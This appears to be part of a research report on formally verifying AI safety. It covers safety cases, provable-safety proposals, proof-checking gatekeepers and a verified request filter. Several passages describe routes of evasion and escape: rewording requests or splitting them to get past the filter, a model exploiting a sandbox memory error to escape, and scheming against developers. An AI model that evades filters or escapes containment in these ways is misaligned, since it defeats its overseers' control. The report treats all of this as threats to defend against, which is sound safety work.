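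### What the incompleteness arguments show

Two recent papers argue that AI verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a single case x, which consists of an input, the system's output and a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

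$$x \text{ complies with the policy} \quad\text{and}\quad K(x) > n$$

Suppose it could. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one of this form, and print the x in it. The program needs only a fixed number of instructions plus the digits of n, so for large n it is shorter than n. K(x) is therefore less than n, which contradicts the proof.

This argument shows that the complexity of x cannot be proved, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974, but it does not involve compliance. It therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all complex cases that comply. For example, suppose a policy limits speed to 30, and a case consists of a million random sensor readings followed by a speed of 25. The case is extremely complex, yet comparing 25 with 30 proves that it complies. Hasan's remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each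 case, also assumes that compliance can be proved.

The argument of Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, is valid but concerns a different task. They consider an AI system A that judges whether computer programs always stop. It may answer "don't know", but its definite answers are never wrong. They then construct a program G, which receives another program P and a record of A's work on P:

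- If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same input and returns a different result.
- Otherwise, G stops immediately.

Let A be a program that judges whether other programs always stop. Another program, G, takes a program's code and a record of A's verdict that it always stops, runs that program on the same input, and returns a different result. If A is never wrong, G always stops, because it only runs programs that do. But A can never reach that verdict about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of the verdict, and G would have to return a result different from its own. Anyone who assumes that A is never wrong can therefore prove that G always stops, but A cannot conclude this. The same limit applies to judging whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always stops and does not enter such a state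 itself. The problem remains under a time limit, because for any limit T, there is a program that A needs almost T steps to judge, although people who trust A have a short proof.

The result applies to a system that must judge arbitrary programs, including ones built from its own code. It does not imply that any particular language model is impossible to verify, and it does not apply to a complete verifier for ReLU networks, which handles a much narrower kind of question. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that a system could solve a vast number of interesting ones. The people in the argument have an advantage over A because they may assume that A is accurate. A new system with this assumption built in could judge G, but it would fail on a new program built from its own code. If developers used such a system to approve every program that another AI writes,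 it could remain sound by rejecting whatever it cannot judge, but it would also reject some safe programs.

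## What certificates could add to a safety case for an advanced model

A certificate is evidence about a network, but it doesn't by itself show that a system is safe. In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, engineers use a safety case to argue from evidence to that conclusion. In a safety case for an advanced AI model, certificates can support parts of the argument, mainly those about small components and the ordinary software around the model.

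### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, then breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the main claim might be that it stays on the runway in daylight. This depends on two smaller claims. The first is that the controller steers correctly for every picture an image generator can produce, which a verifier can prove. The second is that the generator's pictures match what the camera will see, which requires measurements.

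*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence, alongside others such as expert judgement. Its criteria for the quality of formal verification include whether the proofs are sound, whether the verified model corresponds to the implemented system, and whether the verification tool has been shown to be fit for the job (tool qualification).

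AI developers have begun to ask for safety cases too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to the company's own process and required a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The safeguards it describes are alignment, sandboxes that isolate a model from other systems, blocking of harmful activity, and monitoring. They do not include a network certificate, although a sandbox is a program that someone could verify.

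Companies that build on another firm's model need their own safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which four analysts played roles at a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp. They examined whether it could reuse Google DeepMind's published safety justification about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Engineers routinely reuse suppliers' safety justifications for bought-in parts. A certificate for a network would enter a safety case in the same way, and whoever builds the rest of the system would have to make sure that it meets the certificate's assumptions.

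### The aviation precedent

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) presents aviation as the model for AI regulation. The aviation standard ARP 4754 limits how often each function of an aircraft may fail. For a critical function such as flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, since 95% confidence would require about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A second standard, DO-178, therefore regulates how developers write and check software, and requires them to trace each requirement through to the code. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has allowed mathematical proof to replace some of the testing if the developer justifies the method and its assumptions. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

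A trained network has no lines of code that implement particular requirements, so this kind of tracing does not work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a report on how formal methods could contribute to it. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, the same task as in the Collins Aerospace competition benchmark. The report covered properties such as monotonicity and stability under small changes in the readings. The example was cautious because such a network helps plan maintenance and does not fly the aircraft.

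EASA extended its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. EUROCAE, a European standards body, has a working group on certifying networks for aircraft. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, also lists a joint taxonomy from EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE, and a roadmap from the US aviation regulator.

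Levy and Perl prefer to rely on statistics. In their scheme, a regulator sets an acceptable failure probability, and a tool called RoMA estimates the real one. RoMA makes small random changes to an input, records the highest score any wrong label receives after each change, and fits a normal distribution to these scores. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But estimating a failure rate of one in a billion depends on the extreme tail of the fitted curve, where a small departure from the normal distribution matters most. Agreement on more common failures doesn't test that tail. The method also covers only random faults, not attacks. Where a proof is feasible, it is better evidence about very rare failures.

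### Proposals for provable safety

Some researchers want proof to do far more than this. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that safeguards which try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent adversary, so the harm has to be impossible under the laws of physics. In his proposal, a person writes a specification, and a powerful AI produces a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. People do not have to understand the AI or its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark mentions a proof checker only 350 lines long. He would make it illegal to build general AI without at least quantitative limits on its risk.

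*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. The closed-loop certificates for cars and drones have the same structure, with the plant model as the world model.

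"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities", which came out of an international meeting of researchers in 2025, gives proof a smaller role. It lists formal verification alongside robustness testing and interpretability as ways to check that a system meets its specification. It treats checking whether the specification captures what people want as a separate problem.

To conclude from a certificate that an AI system will not cause a particular harm, one needs five premises:

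1. Someone can write the harm as a specification.
2. The specification's input condition covers every input in deployment.
3. The verifier finishes and returns a proof.
4. The result holds for the running system.
5. The property, if true, prevents the harm.

Suppose a large model designs DNA for a laboratory and sends its designs to a synthesis machine. The harm to prevent is the creation of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro used DNA machines as one of their examples, and their critics have focused on it.

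### Writing the harm down

Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what it does in a living body, and biologists have no formula for that. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique of provable safety that such a proof would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

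Much the same is true of harm from other AI systems. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that concern meaning, because they have no mathematical form. An action's harm also depends on its context. If a robot spills water in a laboratory, the spill is a nuisance, but in the home of a person who needs care it could injure someone.

Omohundro replies that nobody proposed an automatic way to judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the approved sequences, and the specification would be that the machine makes only those. A program can check this by comparing strings of letters. The general method is to replace a vaguely defined harm with a stricter rule that a computer can test.

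This answers the objection for the DNA machine, but it makes the machine less useful. The laboratory presumably wanted the model to design new sequences, and it now has to wait for the board to approve each one. An assistant that answers questions in plain language would lose most of its value if it were limited to a list of approved answers. The premise is therefore reasonable for actions that take a few standard forms, but much weaker for open-ended advice.

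### Inputs outside the specification

Deployed systems encounter inputs that their designers did not expect and that a certificate does not cover. A designer can deal with this by checking each input as it arrives. If the specification covers certain ranges of distance and speed, a few lines of code can test whether the current readings are within them and, if not, switch to a simple fallback such as braking. The DNA machine doesn't need a fallback, because its program can compare any string with the list. Corsi and colleagues achieved something similar for robots by accounting for every summary that the foundation model could send to the small network.

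Checking inputs is harder when the specification defines the input set by meaning. To test whether a request is a paraphrase of one in the specification, a program has to interpret the request, so in practice the program would be another unverified network. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a monitor usually has no access to the truth while a system is running. Even a numerical check can pass a wrong value, for instance when a faulty sensor reports a plausible distance.

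### Waiting for the verifier

Hatfield-Dodds considers verifying the weights of large models intractable, and notes that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than anything the tools can usefully verify. The competition results support this, since many of the problems remain unsolved even for tiny transformers. Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical.

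He proposes a gatekeeper instead. The large model can do any computation, but it must send a proof with every action it proposes. A small trusted program checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails, so nobody has to analyse the model's weights. For the car driving towards a wall, the proof can be one line of arithmetic showing that the wall is further away than the stopping distance.

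A gatekeeper works only for actions whose effects someone can prove. No proof exists that an email will not mislead its reader, so the gatekeeper would have to block all emails or let them through unchecked.

Tegmark also proposes to avoid verifying a network's weights by extracting the algorithm it has learned and rewriting that as ordinary code. He and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers and used an automated method to turn it into a Python program. They then proved with the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program, which can replace the network. But programmers already knew how to write a program for addition. People use neural networks mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a dog, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at those.

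### From the proof to the running system

A proof about a program may not hold when the program runs, because of rounding, bugs in the verifier, or software that the proof does not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs and finding a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program needs in order to run, which the proof did not cover.

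Dickson notes that a proof about a DNA machine describes a design, and that a laboratory cannot easily tell whether its machine matches that design in every circuit. Likewise, someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot directly tell which model is answering. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need the support of continuous physical inspection.

Omohundro answers that engineers already manage this kind of gap. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how the finished chips behave. Cryptography can help with remote users, and FairProof has shown for very small networks that a company can prove which weights produced a decision. For a developer that runs its own model on its own machines, meeting the premise mostly takes careful engineering. The case for inspections is stronger for outsiders who have to take the developer's word.

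### Other routes to the same harm

A system can obey its specification and still cause the harm. A customer of the DNA machine could order two approved fragments and join them into a sequence that is not on the list, or use a different machine.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software largely did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented either crash. This is also why Levy and Perl can write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178.

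Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. He cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

A certificate can be useful in a safety case without preventing the harm on its own. The safety case lists the ways the harm could come about and gives evidence about each, and removing a fifth of the risk is well worth the effort. This argument is convincing for a Mars lander, because no adversary is looking for a way to cause harm that the engineers missed. It is less convincing when a person or a capable AI is looking for one, since no verifier can prove that the list is complete.

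### Where the two sides still differ

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of the portfolio, and Dickson expects it to keep making software more reliable. Omohundro says he is mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, and does not propose to verify the weights of a large model.

They do disagree about the value of a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that it only moves the problem, because someone must show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. But an explicit model can help answer that question, because engineers can test it and measure its errors. As with the plant models used for controllers, this is easier when the model describes machines than when it describes people.

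The deeper dispute is whether verified machines could contain a superintelligent AI. Tegmark thinks they could, because even such an AI cannot break the laws of physics. He also wants people to rely on AI tools with verified behaviour. Hatfield-Dodds calls this arrangement unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Omohundro hopes verified hardware would limit what such agents can do. He accepts that an AI hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem, and says his long-term designs require all AI systems to operate inside it.

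The physical argument is sound, but it applies only to machines that people have brought under verified control. Existing proofs cover single components, so they are little evidence that anyone could secure a whole society's infrastructure this way.

### A small verified filter in front of a large model

Developers could use a certificate much sooner for a filter that screens requests before a large model receives them. Suppose a company runs a chemistry assistant. As in the safeNLP benchmark, an encoder turns each request into a point z with 30 coordinates, and a small ReLU classifier gives it a score s(z). The filter blocks the request if the score is zero or more.

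The company collects 2,000 dangerous requests and draws a box around the paraphrases of each. The specification is

$$z \in B_i \;\Rightarrow\; s(z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every box } B_1, \dots, B_{2000}$$

Today's tools can settle problems of this size. Many of the boxes would probably fail at first, as most in safeNLP did, so assume the company retrains the classifier until a verifier proves all 2,000. A classifier that blocked everything would pass too, so the company also has to test that harmless requests get through.

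The certificate guarantees that the filter blocks every request the encoder maps to a point in a box. The encoder therefore affects how many dangerous requests the guarantee covers. A new paraphrase lands in the box only if it falls within the box's range in all 30 coordinates. If it has an independent 99% chance of doing so in each coordinate, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of new paraphrases land in the box.

Now suppose that testers write 1,000 new dangerous requests. Of these, 740 land in a box, so the classifier is certain to block them, and it also blocks 250 of the other 260. The certificate and the number of requests outside the boxes together show that at most about 26% of such requests could get through. Running the filter on all 1,000 shows that 1% do. For requests like these, the ordinary test therefore gives a better estimate than the proof.

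The proof is more useful against someone who keeps rewording a request until it passes. No rewording that stays inside a box will work, however many they try. But they can also try requests outside the boxes, perhaps by writing in code or splitting a question over several messages. If each such attempt has the 10-in-260 chance of success from the test and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 98%. The certificate means the company's testers no longer need to check inside the boxes, but they still have to test everything outside them.

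The safety case for the assistant would combine several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks every point in the 2,000 boxes | proof about the network |
| No request reaches the model without passing the filter | proof about the surrounding software |
| New dangerous requests land in the boxes | testing |
| The filter blocks dangerous requests outside the boxes | testing |
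| The model gives no dangerous help with requests that pass | testing and monitoring |
| The 2,000 requests represent the dangers that matter | expert judgement |

With larger boxes, the proof would cover more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones, which the filter would then have to block.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

The claim that every request passes through the filter concerns ordinary code, and proofs about code have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

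The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library many varied inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs use a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They apply to the compiled code, so a compiler mistake cannot invalidate them.

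OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files.

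These certificates are limited in the same way as those for networks. They do not cover functions that the tests never call, and a library that returned wrong answers without crashing would pass. A separate proof for zlib in the Linux kernel goes further and shows that the code follows the published description of the compression format. Such a proof is possible because engineers had already written that description.

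An AI developer would probably gain most from verifying the sandbox, the code that calls the filters and the system that records what a model does. A rule such as "no program in the sandbox can open a network connection" is precise enough to prove. Such proofs matter more as models get better at finding and exploiting bugs, because a model could use a memory error in the sandbox to escape. A proof would rule out escape through such an error, but not by other means, such as a stolen password or an administrator's mistake in setting up the sandbox.

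Proofs about the software that runs a network do not certify the network's behaviour. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Even if a proof established that the program multiplies them correctly and never reads outside its own memory, the model could still write instructions for a weapon. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program handles as data.

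### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs about software took years of expert work. The standard example, the operating system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years to verify. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make such work cheap, because it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up when a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. The 123 libraries support this forecast. Anthropic has also used a team of Claude agents to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, with about six billion tokens of output. The premise that the verifier finishes has become far easier to satisfy for the software around a model.

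Verification of large networks has hardly changed so far. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code is safe, for instance that a loop stops before the end of a buffer because an earlier line checked the length. A proof can spell out that reason in full. A trained network comes with no such reasons, so a proof has to go through cases one by one unless someone can explain how the network works. AI could perhaps find such explanations. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross used explanations to shorten proofs about very small transformers, but nobody has yet produced a proof of this kind for a large language model. If NP and co-NP differ, some true properties of networks have no short proof.

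Many properties also do not hold for the network. When Claude found a bug in a library, it could change the faulty lines and then prove the corrected program safe. A network has no such lines to correct, so its developers have to adjust weights that also affect its behaviour on other inputs, and then verify it again.

AI can still help with networks indirectly, by writing better verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck, or by producing the proofs that a gatekeeper requires. Both would make proof more useful without anyone having to analyse a frontier model's weights.

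As proofs become easier to produce, the other premises become more important. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their example supports their argument. An engineer at Anthropic had a Claude model formalise the code of a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. This did not prove the toolkit correct, because a checked proof applies only to the formal model and specification it uses. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified.

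Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, and a program confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean. No library contains an agreed formal statement of the claim that a model will not help anyone build a weapon.
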